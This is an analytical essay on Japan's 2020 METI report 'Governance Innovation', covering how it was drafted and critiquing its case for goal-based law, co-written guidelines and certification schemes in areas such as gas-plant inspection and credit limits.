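# Japan's 2020 "Governance Innovation" report: redesigning law and architecture for Society 5.0

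## How the report came to be written

*Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0* is a policy report on how to govern businesses that run on software and artificial intelligence. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published it on 13 July 2020, after a study group of academics, lawyers and business people had spent most of a year on it. The group argues that the usual tools of business regulation (detailed rules, periodic inspections, blame for individuals) work badly once software makes decisions that take effect in the physical world. It proposes that laws set goals, that officials, companies and citizens write non-binding guidelines together, that companies explain how they meet the goals, and that sanctions reward cooperation after an accident. These proposals have no legal force. George Shishido, the group's vice chair, calls the text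 a summary of discussion in an internal government committee, but hopes people will read it as more than a "bureaucratic document".

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the human-centred society it wants, in which cyberspace and physical space are joined closely enough to bring economic growth and solve social problems. The number comes from the Cabinet Office, which counts hunter-gatherer society as 1.0, agrarian as 2.0, industrial as 3.0 and the information society as 4.0. In METI's account, the step from 4.0 to 5.0 comes when people no longer have to interpret data and act on it themselves. For example, a driver using satellite navigation types in an address, reads the screen and turns the wheel. In a self-driving car, software picks a course using data from cameras and other sensors, and the steering and brakes carry it out. The sensors then register the result, and the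 loop starts again. A system that works this way is called a cyber-physical system. METI's other examples include automated financial trading, service robots, and cities where software would run transport, energy and water.

### The G20 statement and the growth plan

The phrase "governance innovation" was used in diplomacy before it became the report's title. Japan chaired the G20 in 2019, and the trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, with METI's minister, Hiroshige Seko, as one of three chairs. In their joint statement, the G20 (2019) ministers gave the phrase its own heading. They promised to remove barriers to innovation and cited regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under relaxed rules, as a flexible approach already used in some countries. They also wrote that governance should welcome innovation and change its own methods, "while not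 losing legal certainty". METI's executive summary quotes the promise about barriers but omits the condition about legal certainty. The omission matters a little because companies have less certainty about what they must do when a law states only a goal.

METI had commercial reasons for its interest. In slides dated 28 November 2019, *Policy Trends in the Use of AI and Data*, its officials wrote that foreign platforms had won the first contest, over online data, and had turned Japanese firms into "tenant farmers". They expected the next contest to be over data from factories, hospitals and vehicles, where they believed Japan still had strengths. They argued that the first country to use digital technology in such serious settings would win, and that Japan should therefore overhaul a regulatory philosophy dating from the Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century.

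The cabinet adopted its growth strategy on 21 June 2019, less than two weeks after the Tsukuba meeting. The Cabinet of Japan's *Growth Strategy Action Plan* (2019) compared AI and big data to electrification, as technologies that affect every industry, and concluded that Japan would have to rebuild its economic and social system to profit from them. It called for a cross-sector review of regulation suited to the digital era before the fiscal year ended in March 2020. One method it named was co-regulation, in which private parties help write the rules that meet goals set by law. The review was not to weaken the safety that existing rules provided.

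On 3 October the Council on Investments for the Future, the government's growth-policy council, chose mobility, finance and building for trials. In mobility, officials wanted to know whether AI and constant monitoring of a factory could simplify the final inspection of new cars, and whether data from driverless vehicles could simplify type approval. In finance, they asked whether transaction records could identify people who could qualify as professional investors, and whether such records could guide the sale of products to elderly customers. Banks would also look at pooling their checks for money laundering. The building trials would use a drone with an infrared camera to survey outer walls, and sensors to judge the wear on lift ropes, which inspectors examine by eye and with measuring tools. The government put about 3 billion yen into the revised 2019 budget for research and development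 in the three fields, and in December the council announced a new committee to work out what future regulation should look like.

The council chose these fields while METI's study group was still arguing over an early draft. The trials were therefore not a test of the group's model, though both go back to the cabinet's June plan.

### Who wrote it

Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, chaired METI's Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0. Shishido, the vice chair, is a law professor at the same university. Seven of the thirteen members were academics: four in law, two in economics, and one, Seiko Shirasaka of Keio University, in system design. Two were partners in law firms, and the remaining four came from the electronics company NEC, the auditor PricewaterhouseCoopers Arata, the crowdfunding firm Crowd Realty and the AI company PKSHA Technology. Yoshiaki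 Ichikawa, a specialist in rule-making, and Chizuru Suga, who headed the World Economic Forum's technology centre in Japan, were observers.

The ministry supplied the secretariat, with help from NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting. Keita Nishiyama was director-general of the responsible bureau, Yohei Matsuda ran its Digital Economy Division, and Hiroki Habuka, a deputy director there, led the project.

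The two prefaces show the mix of disciplines. Yanagawa writes about companies that know more than their regulators, a situation economists had long studied in banking. Shishido writes about courts and the rule of law, and thinks that without them nobody would have reason to trust the new arrangements.

### From outline to draft

Officials had prepared an outline and a summary of the report for the first meeting on 27 August 2019, according to METI's agenda for the first meeting (2019), so the members influenced it mostly as editors and critics. They began with reports from study trips to Denmark and Singapore, then discussed the outline. According to METI's minutes of the first meeting (2019), one member broadly favoured replacing law with computer code. The member thought code might replace statutes that regulate particular industries, but should not replace laws such as the civil code,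 which give form to values a society has built up over time. Shishido's preface makes much the same distinction. The same member also thought the report should somewhat surprise an international audience.

People around METI took the idea to the public early, in a workshop on 5 September at the Tokyo finance conference FIN/SUM. FIN/SUM's *How to Realize the New Governance Model* (2019) states that power over people's decisions "has been shifting from law to code".

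At the second meeting, on 19 September, members complained that the draft focused too much on law and too little on markets, social norms and technical design. According to METI's minutes of the meeting (2019), they also wanted the draft to make clear that the ultimate aim was a human-centred society, and that promoting innovation and securing trust were intermediate goals.

The draft drew its sharpest criticism at the third meeting, on 16 October 2019. It promised a human-centred society but did not include individuals and communities among its stakeholders, which one member called odd, according to METI's minutes. Others agreed that civil society should watch whether companies misuse AI, and that the report should give it the means to do so. One pointed out that if information becomes too concentrated in private hands, only government is strong enough to reverse this. Members also asked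 METI to make clear that the report was not about regulating Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, a subject that was drawing public attention at the time.

METI accepted the main point. The published text treats communities and individuals, like government and business, as actors in every phase of governance, and METI describes their new role as a move from "passive beneficiaries to active evaluators". In March 2020 Shishido told the group that putting individuals and communities forward had been very important, but that the report was still weak on how to strengthen them and would look like a statement of industry's interests unless this was addressed.

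By the fourth meeting, on 20 November, members were working on details and presentation. They noted that the problems in the third chapter did not connect to the solutions offered later. Several comments in METI's minutes of the fourth meeting (2019) assume that everyone makes mistakes, including government, and conclude that any system of rules needs a way to reconsider its rules. One member cited Condorcet, the French Enlightenment thinker, for the view that institutions become outdated as science advances. Members advised against using "code" in the title because readers might take it to mean a legal code. They preferred "architecture", though they were still disputing its meaning four months later. They also thought the cover design emphasized cyberspace too much, and someone suggested asking Westerners for their opinion of it.

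### Public comments and "version 1"

METI released the draft in December 2019, according to *I&J and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry Organize Workshop* (2020), published by the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a Paris-based body that works on cross-border internet law. The network was not a neutral observer, because METI had cited it as an example of cooperation between governments, companies and civil society (*I&J Referenced in Government of Japan Report on Governance Innovation*, 2020). In January officials and two members presented the draft at a conference on governance innovation held by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. On 25 February the network and METI held a workshop in Tokyo for officials from Japan, the European Union, Germany and Denmark and for more than 35 companies, universities and think tanks.

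The study group met again on 18 March 2020 to discuss the reactions. METI's agenda for the fifth meeting (2020) lists responses from the EU, Denmark, Singapore, the World Economic Forum and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, among others. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer in the group, reported a complaint in the public comments that the group had too many members from the humanities and social sciences, and said that computer scientists in particular had sent detailed criticisms. Masujima wanted a text that such readers could bear to read, and proposed that computer scientists review it.

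The complaint was fair, because the group was writing about software that takes over the work of law and had no academic computer scientist, although it did have members from technology companies and an expert in system design. According to METI's minutes of the fifth meeting, Matsuda replied for the ministry that it had already consulted a computer scientist, a Professor Sato, who had made the same criticism. METI accepted that it needed expert review. It said it would cut passages that caused misunderstanding on side issues, add material where necessary, and consider bringing computer scientists into the group.

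Nishiyama, by contrast, had presented the draft at the OECD and talked with other governments, and saw no need to make it much more specialised. It was meant to start a discussion with leading people in the field in each country, and it did not have to explain everything. Yanagawa agreed with Nishiyama on the main point. The body of the text would stay largely as it was, and the effort would go into explaining terms, especially "architecture". METI later widened the group. METI's minutes of the ninth meeting (2020), held that August, show that the two observers had become members and three more people had joined, while a civil-law scholar and a crisis-management lawyer attended as observers.

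The March meeting also settled the title, which in Japanese now refers to redesigning law and architecture "toward realising" Society 5.0. Masujima approved on the grounds that the report should express the government's will to bring about that society, and could then serve as a position paper on what the law should become.

Nishiyama said that METI had made "version 1" and would now spread it, deepen it, and widen both the membership and the range of issues. People later labeled the report "Ver.1", which fits that plan. A second report followed in July 2021 and a third in August 2022, according to METI's *Overview of the Governance Innovation Reports* (2022). Ichikawa suggested that economists estimate the economic effect, as the EU does for its large initiatives. Nishiyama agreed that figures would help, but did not want the kind of "10 trillion yen" claims that the ministry often made.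 Yanagawa closed by saying that much of Japan still ran on paper seals, and that the debate could become more advanced without changing that.

### Governance for, of and by innovation

The published report sets three aims to be pursued together. *Governance for innovation* means that law should support new technologies and services, not obstruct them. *Governance of innovation* means controlling the risks they bring, such as unpredictable accidents, discrimination that software learns from its data, or attacks on power plants. This is meant to protect life, health, property, privacy, democracy and fair competition. *Governance by innovation* means using technology to do the governing, as when a sensor checks a lift rope. METI supports this last aim because there is more data than people can process, Japan's shrinking population leaves fewer people to manage risks, and COVID-19 had restricted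 travel. The mention of the pandemic shows that METI revised this passage after the December draft.

METI admits that the first two aims conflict, because removing rules to help innovation makes new risks harder to control, and adding rules to control those risks holds innovation back. To resolve this, the study group proposes changing who governs and how, with companies, communities and individuals taking on part of the work.

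*Governance Innovation Ver.3* (2022) repeated the same three aims, and a member of the public objected that innovation is a means, not the highest goal of Society 5.0. The commenter wrote that a human-centred society and the varied happiness of each person in it should come first. In its replies to comments, METI agreed that people's happiness and freedom were the final goal and said governance was a means to it. It referred the commenter to the second report, of 2021, for the argument.

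That answer clarifies METI's position in 2022 but is less convincing as a defense of the 2020 wording. Members had asked for this ranking in September 2019, yet the published summary begins its case for reform with the need to "maximize innovation throughout society" and turns to risks and basic values afterward. Elsewhere METI calls for stronger protection of those values than before, but it lists the three aims side by side. The 2020 text has no rule for choosing between them when they conflict, which makes it more important who sets the goals.

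## Why the report says detailed rules no longer work

### Stages, actors and forces

METI divides governance into three stages. Rule-making means creating or revising anything that steers behaviour, from statutes and industry standards to an app's source code. Monitoring means collecting information about what companies, people and machines do. Enforcement means any response once a problem comes to light, including lawsuits and falling share prices as well as fines and lost licences. Three kinds of actor can take part at each stage: the state, businesses, and communities and individuals.

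METI bases its account of the means these actors use on the work of Lawrence Lessig, an American constitutional scholar who named four forces that regulate behaviour: law, architecture, markets and social norms. Law works through the threat of penalties, markets through prices, and norms through other people's disapproval. Architecture, in Lessig's sense, is any physical or technical means of affecting what people do, such as a speed bump, which slows even a driver who has never read the traffic code. METI assigns law mainly to the state, architecture to businesses, and markets and norms to communities and individuals.

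The study group thinks architecture is becoming more powerful relative to law, markets and norms. A website's designers decide which articles and advertisements visitors see and what they can do next, and visitors go along with this, often without noticing. The other three affect these choices only indirectly, when a company changes its software for fear of a penalty, a loss of value or public criticism. METI argues that these pressures are weaker online because outsiders cannot easily inspect complex software and companies can rewrite it quickly. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join, also tend to produce monopolies that customers cannot easily leave. METI acknowledges that Lessig made much the same complaint about the internet years earlier, but it thinks the problem becomes more serious in Society 5.0 because software now also makes decisions for cars, factories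 and cities.

### The dispute over "architecture"

The members never fully agreed on what "architecture" meant. According to METI's minutes of March 2020, Shirasaka pointed out that its scope differs between computer science, Lessig's work and Society 5.0. The draft used Lessig's definition, which Shirasaka found too narrow because engineers' reference architectures cover rules, organisations and governance as well as technology. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law scholar at Kyoto University, had tried and failed to define the term for another book. He suggested giving only the core meaning and acknowledging that people use the word in different ways. Nishiyama worried that reconciling all the uses would create new inconsistencies, and Habuka proposed a simple definition with explanatory notes.

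The published text adopts an international engineering standard's definition of architecture as the "fundamental concepts or properties of a system" and the principles of its design. A system here includes people and organisations. But the list of four forces still uses Lessig's narrower meaning, which makes the argument harder to follow. The claim that architecture is gaining influence relative to law makes sense only if architecture means technical design, because the broad definition includes rules and therefore law itself. METI uses the broad definition when it later asks experts to design the architecture "necessary for governance", since those experts would decide what to leave to law and what to leave to companies' own rules.

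### Four conditions for the old model

METI counts more than 240 Japanese statutes that regulate particular industries or activities through detailed duties, periodic inspection and punishment. It believes this old model suited a society where technology changed slowly, people gathered the data and made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders.

The state could write rules in advance when technology and business models changed slowly. When they change quickly, lawmakers cannot tell where the risks will be, and rules written for older technology can burden activities that carry little risk. Legal definitions of industries can also stop matching how services are provided. Japanese payment law, for example, regulated banks and money-transfer firms separately, while software was splitting their services into functions that companies could recombine.

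Periodic inspection made sense when people had to collect the data. But it is inefficient to put a well-run site through the procedure, and a dangerous fault can go undiscovered until the next visit. Inspectors also have trouble with software, since few could quickly understand the source code even if a company handed it over. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, for example, went undetected for about six years.

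When people made all the decisions, a court could usually find someone to hold responsible. Regulators could also approve software by checking that it followed the rules its designers had written, but that check does not work for a system that learns its behaviour from data.

A state can normally apply its law only to conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, and its officials cannot use their powers abroad without the other state's consent. It may therefore be unable to enforce its law against an anonymous operator in another country. METI adds that differing national rules are a particular burden for small companies that want to trade abroad.

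### Plant inspection

METI illustrates the first two problems with the High Pressure Gas Safety Act of 1951, which covers facilities such as refineries and chemical plants. An ordinary plant under the Act has to stop once a year for a safety inspection. Legally required inspections like this are often designed for people, who look at the equipment or tap it with a hammer while an expert supervises. METI argues that sensors and cameras could monitor the equipment continuously and detect faults too subtle for people to notice.

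The law already allowed "Super Certified" operators to run for up to eight years without stopping if they used technology such as connected sensors and had a good internal system for managing risk. They still had to carry out inspections, but did not have to shut down for them. According to METI's slides of March 2018, the ministry created the scheme in April 2017, and the oil company JXTG's refineries at Kawasaki and Sakai were the first to qualify.

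METI's comparison of one year with eight leaves out a middle tier. As Tetsuya Nozawa (2019) explained in JXTG's technical journal, an operator with ordinary certification could already run continuously for up to four years. Moving up to Super Certification therefore doubled a large refinery's maximum and also let it choose its own inspection methods. In April 2023 METI counted only 16 operators with Super Certification and 68 with ordinary certification, against about 15,000 uncertified producers in the law's first class. Most of the benefit went to oil and petrochemical plants, because batch plants have to stop regularly anyway, as METI noted when it set up a separate scheme for them.

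An amendment of June 2022, in force since December 2023, replaced both tiers. The government's English version of the *High Pressure Gas Safety Act* (1951), published on Japanese Law Translation, calls the new certified firms "Accredited Advanced Safety Providers". They come in two grades, A and B, which roughly match the old tiers. Applicants must show commitment from top management, sound risk management, suitable technology and protection against cyberattack. New compliance duties followed the discovery of legal violations at companies certified under the old scheme. Under METI's plans of April 2023, a director must take charge of safety, auditors must check the arrangements, and the company must have a set procedure for reporting violations.

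The amendment also removed the word "periodically" from these firms' inspection duty. They still normally inspect at fixed intervals, but the minister can accept other timing where constant monitoring makes it safe. Certified firms inspect their own plants and keep the records instead of filing them. METI planned to visit at least once in each certification period, around the middle. By 11 March 2026, METI had certified 23 sites, nine at grade A and 14 at grade B.

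This history supports METI's view that sensors can justify a different inspection regime. It also shows that companies trusted to inspect themselves sometimes broke the law, and that the state responded with more detailed requirements for their internal organisation.

Plant inspection is less clear evidence that law cannot keep up. In March 2021, Kanagawa Prefecture told plant operators that inspection rules requiring a "visual" check now allowed a visual "or similar" method, so that they could use drones with cameras. In April 2020, three days after the government adopted its COVID-19 policy, METI gave large petrochemical sites four more months for inspections that were falling due. Changing the statute took much longer, and the new scheme started two years after an advisory council's report in December 2021. The speed of legal change depends a good deal on whether it needs parliament or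 only the ministry, and METI's diagnosis mostly doesn't separate the two.

### Blame for unpredictable systems

Japanese civil and criminal law generally hold people liable for harm they caused intentionally or negligently. The threat of punishment makes people take more care when they can foresee the results of their actions. METI argues that this reasoning fails for complex systems that include AI. If nobody could have predicted an accident, a court will struggle to decide who was at fault, and punishing someone may do little to prevent the next one.

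METI expects two harmful effects if the law keeps looking for a negligent person. First, developers and users face a legal risk they cannot calculate, which may discourage them from introducing new systems. METI's example of a prosecution that may deter innovators is the case of Winny, a file-sharing program whose developer faced criminal charges over users' copyright infringement, though METI concedes that this case did not involve autonomous decisions. Second, unclear liability gives developers and users a reason to hide problems, which is easy with software because outsiders cannot see what happened. The people who could correct the system then never learn what went wrong.

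A better example is research METI cites in which several pricing programs, each designed independently to maximise profit, operated in the same market. The programs reacted to one another and set higher prices than any of them would have set alone, which none of the designers had foreseen. The effect on customers resembles that of a cartel, but the sellers have made no agreement that a court could find. METI asks which designer would be at fault, and adds that designers would not learn from a penalty what precautions to take in future.

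The example proves a little less than METI wants. Once researchers have published such a result, a seller can foresee that pricing programs may collude, even without knowing when or how. A court could then ask whether the seller tested for collusion or watched its prices. Liability also doesn't always require foreseeability. METI's own footnote lists cases where Japanese law imposes it without fault, including nuclear accidents and oil spills from tankers. This settles who pays when nobody was negligent, but it doesn't remove the motive to hide an accident. METI's case is therefore stronger on concealment, for which deferred prosecution agreements are one of the remedies it proposes.

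### Companies, the public or code in charge

If the state cannot regulate effectively through detailed rules, others might be able to. METI considers three alternatives but does not think any of them is enough alone.

Companies could govern themselves. They design the systems and hold the data, so they can check operations continuously and correct faults early. But a company that judges itself, or leaves the judging to its industry association, has a conflict of interest, and its rules have not gone through a democratic process. METI would therefore require disclosure and give companies incentives to govern fairly.

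Communities and individuals could discipline companies through purchases, reviews and public criticism. They bring a wider range of values than a small group of officials, and their pressure reaches foreign companies that Japanese law may not. Losing users can also lead to further losses, because a network becomes less useful as people leave. But the public often cannot see how a service works, and inflammatory or false claims spread easily. If a company has a monopoly, dissatisfied users have no other service to switch to. Formal complaints don't help much either, since Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center received only 177 applications for its dispute-resolution service in 2018.

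The state could also govern through software, by requiring companies to send it live data or to install code that makes unlawful operations impossible. METI sees some technical advantages in this, since code handles formulas and complicated conditions better than legal prose and can adjust its limits as circumstances change.

A software-enforced rule is dangerous because nobody can break it. When people break an ordinary law, a court may reinterpret it or find it invalid, or lawmakers may change it. If software blocks the act from the start, there is no violation to bring to court, and people may forget that the rule exists. According to METI, members raised this concern at the September 2019 meeting. They wanted regular reviews and a written explanation of why each system was designed as it was, and thought officials owed the public more justification for rules in code than for ordinary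 rules. One member added that existing statutes were hardly reviewed on time either. The published report calls the danger "critically important" and also warns of excessive government surveillance. Its minimum conditions are that such rules be transparent and open to review.

METI proposes combining the three so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Each also depends on the others to some extent. The public can check companies only if companies disclose enough information, and companies have little reason to do so unless the state or the public can penalize them for withholding it.

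### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

METI argues from examples and does not estimate how often Japanese rules fall behind technology, how long they stay behind, or what the delay costs. The economic assessment that Ichikawa suggested in March 2020 might have supplied some of these estimates, but the published report does not include one. Some relevant figures did exist in METI's field. In a December 2021 summary, reproduced in its April 2023 slides, METI put the number of notifications, permits and similar procedures for high-pressure gas at 240,000 a year. This figure measures the burden of the procedures, but not how many of them were out of date.

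Yanagawa writes in the preface that Japan may also take a long time to revise its laws because it has a strong habit of trying to make them without any mistakes. If so, a parliament more willing to correct its mistakes later could avoid some of the delay without a new model of governance.

The report's argument about AI is too broad. METI's English text states that AI's parameters change from time to time with the data it receives, so regulators cannot evaluate it as they would an ordinary program. This is true of systems that keep learning in use, but many models' parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, which a regulator can test repeatedly before approving it. METI's other point, that people cannot easily trace how a deep-learning system reached a decision, also applies to fixed models, so it is a stronger reason to change how regulators check AI.

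A member of the group also objected that static things do not turn into dynamic ones, and that society instead adds dynamic elements to the static ones it already has, according to METI's summary of the October 2019 meeting. The published report still contrasts a slow "physical-centric" society with a fast "cyber-centric" one. The member's view seems more accurate, because gas tanks and lift ropes will still need inspection, and a detailed rule may remain the cheapest way to make much of this equipment safe. METI also records a member's comment in September that statutes lag behind technology, but that guidelines, social norms, markets and trust fill part of the gap.

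### The wider argument about pace

The idea that law falls behind technology, known as the "pacing problem", is much older than METI's report. "There has always been a pacing problem", the bioethicist Wendell Wallach remarked in a 2018 article on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, though he and others worried that the pace had increased. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged*, Srivathsan Karanai Margan uses the term only for an unreasonable delay, because rules normally come after inventions. This distinction would have helped METI, which does not say how much delay is too much.

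Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, comes closest to METI's view. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), Schrepel argues that a definition of AI that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027. Schrepel proposes a law with built-in ways to monitor its effects and revise it. The reason, according to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, is that AI develops properties nobody can predict, while the EU drafts rules as if progress were linear.

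Other writers accept that the gap exists but do not want lawmakers to rush to close it. Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, warns that changing the regulatory regime for every innovation risks getting governance wrong, and uses finance theory to argue that delay has value. An article at Lawfare, a site on law and security, likewise treats premature regulation as more damaging than continued study. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes furthest, concluding that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". One of its concerns is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant for them.

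METI could accept part of this criticism, since it also opposes detailed rules for technologies that lawmakers do not yet understand. The two sides disagree about the laws Japan already has. Defenders of restraint would want evidence that a particular rule does harm before changing it, and the plant-inspection scheme shows that Japan could make such changes one at a time. But METI wants to change how laws are written in general. The worry about capture also applies to METI's plan, because it gives companies a large role in writing the guidelines.

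## Laws that set goals, and guidelines written jointly

Under METI's design, a law would name the value it protects and let companies choose how to protect it. METI reasons that the ultimate aims of law, such as safety, privacy, democracy and fair competition, hardly change when technology does. A rule that prescribes one technology also gives that technology an advantage over its rivals. The English version mistakenly leaves the choice of means to "the public sector's voluntary efforts". The Japanese text leaves it to private actors and expressly not to the government, which is the only reading that fits the argument.

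METI's example is Japan's September 2018 safety guidelines for self-driving vehicles. Their goal is that automated driving should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents in the conditions the vehicle was designed for. They also set ten qualitative requirements, on matters such as cybersecurity, data recorders and information for users. METI approves of keeping the requirements qualitative because manufacturers can then combine technologies as they like. But the goal depends on what was reasonably foreseeable, and METI argues elsewhere that people often cannot foresee what such systems will do. So a manufacturer and a regulator could agree on the goal but disagree about whether a particular crash violated it.

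METI also expects laws that set goals to make regulation more proportionate. A company with great influence on society would have to protect the legal interest more carefully, and one whose business carries little risk could use a cheaper method.

### What a goal leaves open

METI concedes that laws that set goals have drawbacks. Officials gain discretion, so companies find it harder to tell what the law prohibits. Firms without expert staff struggle to account for what they do. Some companies will then do more than the law requires, and others less.

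On this choice, METI cites, among other works, *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who set a speed limit do this work once, in advance. If they only forbid excessive speed, each driver has to judge on the road what counts as excessive, and a court has to judge it again afterwards. Detailed rules therefore tend to be cheaper when the same situation comes up often, and open standards when situations are rare or vary a great deal.

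METI recommends laws that set goals as its "basic policy" because technology changes fast, but it does not consider how often the same situation recurs. This seems to matter in high-pressure gas safety, which METI itself regulates. Many of Japan's uncertified gas producers presumably run similar equipment, so one detailed rule may cost them less than thousands of separate safety analyses.

Another difficulty is that a regulator has to measure performance somehow, and a company can design its product to pass the test without achieving the goal. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. The emissions limits it evaded were already close to METI's ideal, since an emissions limit states a result and leaves the engine design to the manufacturer. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines the scandal as an example of this weakness in performance-based regulation.

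### Guidelines between law and code

METI's main remedy for vague goals is non-binding guidelines and standards. The guidelines would help engineers turn laws written in ordinary language into working systems, and METI expects some to include system designs or even source code. Businesses that run the systems would write the guidelines with users, engineers, academics, lawyers and auditors, an arrangement METI calls co-regulation. METI hopes this will especially help small firms, which often cannot afford to work out compliance on their own.

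In Kaplow's terms, a guideline is like a rule in that it saves many companies from each having to work out what the law requires, but a company may depart from a guideline. METI expects companies to meet the law's goal by their own methods where the guidelines do not fit or none exist, and to explain to outsiders how they have done so.

Japan already had several versions of this arrangement. Safety laws for electrical appliances and gas once specified the size, shape and material of each product. The government rewrote them to state only the essential performance required, and it now publishes a list of standards that companies can use to show that they comply. Private bodies wrote many of these standards. Financial statutes give certified industry associations a formal role in regulation.

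No statute specifically governs "information banks", which manage people's personal data on their behalf. Two ministries wrote the certification guidelines, and an industry body, the Information Technology Federation of Japan, certifies the banks. (The English report mistakenly describes the federation as an information bank.) METI likes this scheme because officials can revise it without going to parliament, but this also means that parliament has not approved it.

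METI acknowledges a trade-off between public and private authorship of guidelines. Those issued by the government fit more clearly into the legal system and make it easier to act against violators, but private authors know more about actual practice and can respond faster.

METI also warns that guidelines could end up working like law and hold back innovation, so it says companies should feel free to depart from them. This is a weak safeguard, because METI also wants the government to certify some companies that follow the guidelines. Most cautious managers would conform for the chance to show customers a certificate, rather than try to persuade everyone that a better method works.

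In credit card security, a private standard named in guidelines has become the benchmark for a legal duty. Japan's Installment Sales Act, which covers credit cards, requires companies to take the measures needed to protect card numbers. A council on card security writes the practical guidelines and revises them every year. Under these guidelines, card companies and payment processors are to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's own security standard. METI's slides on the Act, updated in 2023, list compliance with PCI DSS or something at least equivalent as the required measure, with improvement orders and fines for violations. The option of an equivalent measure leaves companies some freedom in how they comply.

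Annual revision is faster than amending a statute, but it has not been enough to stop card fraud. Losses reached a record of about 43.7 billion yen in 2022, and 94% of them involved stolen card numbers. These figures can't be compared with what would have happened under detailed rules, but they show why METI is right that guidelines will not fully solve the problem of keeping up.

### Review, sandboxes and tiers of law

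Because guidelines also become outdated, METI wants frequent reviews of every layer. Reviewers would ask whether society still needs what a rule was originally meant to achieve and, if so, whether a law, a guideline or self-regulation would best achieve it. They would use monitoring data wherever possible. Disputes would also provide evidence, since a company or individual who challenges a regulation may show that it no longer makes sense. A court could then hear experts and decide whether the regulation needs review, while officials and private bodies reconsidered the guidelines. METI sets no timetable and does not say who would have to act on a review's findings.

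The regulatory sandbox is the most developed part of this plan. Japan opened its sandbox in August 2018, two years after Britain's financial regulator opened one. Trials run for a limited period with a limited group of participants, either within existing rules or under a special exemption. Japan's version covers all laws, not only financial ones. An independent committee assesses the projects and can send recommendations to the responsible minister through the prime minister. The government had approved 13 projects by the end of November 2019. METI gives changing the law as the sandbox's purpose but does not report how many of the projects led to a change.

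Members of the study group also sketched how the whole body of law might look, in three tiers:

- The first tier is general law, such as the civil and criminal codes, which sets out social norms and the rules of the market.
- The second consists of regulatory laws that state protected interests and basic principles and mostly act after the event. Their specific content would come from a "reference architecture", an agreed model for designing systems.
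- The third adds duties for particular sectors or for very powerful companies, partly through agreements between them and the government.

The members compared the second tier to corporate tax law, which relies on fair accounting practice to calculate a company's profit. This comparison is in tension with the rest of the report, because accounting practice affects how much tax a company owes, and a reference architecture that worked the same way would be much more than advice. The members seem to have recognized this, because they wanted audits of the body that writes the architecture and of its procedures. They also wanted procedures to control the agreements in the third tier, where a powerful company would be negotiating its own obligations.

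METI describes the government's new role as a facilitator, no longer the sole provider of rules. Officials might set up a discussion without attending it. But "facilitator" understates the government's remaining power, because it would still set the legal goals, certify companies and send officials to review their systems. Where markets fail, it would also lead in deciding what to leave to business.

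### Credit limits as a test case

The Installment Sales Act is also the best evidence of how goal-based law works in practice. It set a uniform ceiling on credit, based on criteria such as a cardholder's income and household size. METI thought past purchases were better information. With a customer's consent, a company could analyse them to set a personal limit and still keep bad debts within a certain range.

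On 3 March 2020, the cabinet adopted a bill to allow this. It became Act No. 64 of 2020 and took effect on 1 April 2021, according to METI's explanatory slides. METI calls the approach "pledge and review". A company shows METI its screening method and the related internal controls. Once certified, it can use that method in place of the statutory calculation. METI looks at the company's delinquency rate (the share of customers' debt that is overdue) before certification and in a report after each business year. If the screening is seriously inadequate, METI can order improvements or withdraw the certificate.

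The payment company Merpay received the first certificate in August 2021, for a model based on customers' past transactions and payments. Orient Corporation, a large consumer-credit company, received one in June 2023 for its own scoring model. At the end of March 2025, METI's register listed 244 companies, of which four were certified. The other two, Famima Digital One and Nudge, had started in a more lightly regulated category that the same amendment created for credit limits of up to 100,000 yen.

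The amendment worked as law, but four years later fewer than 2% of card companies were using its main innovation. The register does not record why. Many of the 244 companies are card subsidiaries of regional banks, and they may have too little data to build a model or may be content with the old calculation. As with certification for plant inspection, goal-based law seems to appeal mainly to companies that have the resources to design their own ways of complying.

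The scheme is also less flexible than the theory behind it. METI's application guide of March 2024 requires a company to obtain certification again if it wants to change its screening method or the organisation responsible for it. This makes sense as protection for borrowers, but it could slow down a company that wants to improve its model often, and frequent improvement was part of the case for using data.

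Delinquency is an imperfect measure as well. METI can use it to see whether customers pay on time, but not whether they skip meals or borrow elsewhere to do so. An average can also hide problems in one group. To protect people whom the general measure might miss, METI added a more specific demand when Japan lowered the age of adulthood to 18 in April 2022. It asked card companies to track delinquency among 18- and 19-year-olds separately and keep it from rising, and from the 2023 fiscal year it asked them to report the figure.

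### Who decides what is good enough

When a law sets goals, someone has to decide how much delinquency is acceptable or how safe a self-driving car must be. The study group discussed this in March 2020, when most of the report was already written. According to METI's minutes, Nishiyama, the ministry's director-general, had encountered the problem in work on plant safety and drones. He said that once a law specifies performance, officials have to ask who gets a say in what performance society wants. Meetings like the study group's tend to attract people who know the technology being supplied, and the suppliers' idea of its value may differ from everyone else's. Nishiyama thought the discussion would lead nowhere unless it also settled who should take part and how.

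Inatani, the Kyoto law scholar, doubted that a standard set only by interested parties, engineers and experts would be sound, and wanted the group to work out whom to include, why, and what procedure to use when standards change. Two outside academics, Professors Sato and Chiba, had commented that power was moving to private companies and their software. Inatani took this seriously and warned that without an answer the group would be discussing mere economic policy. Shishido's warning that the report could look like a statement of industry's interests was a reply to these remarks.

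Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer in the group, noted that projects in Japan, including the rebuilding of apartment blocks, had stalled because one party refused consent. Wider participation could therefore make rules fairer but also impossible to agree on.

The published report does not resolve this. It calls for a wide range of participants but gives businesses the central place among them. It provides no method for choosing consumer representatives or settling disagreements, and it does not require drafters to answer objections. The Japanese text suggests at one point that procedures for writing laws and guidelines could include users and consumers or their representatives, but the English version omits this sentence.

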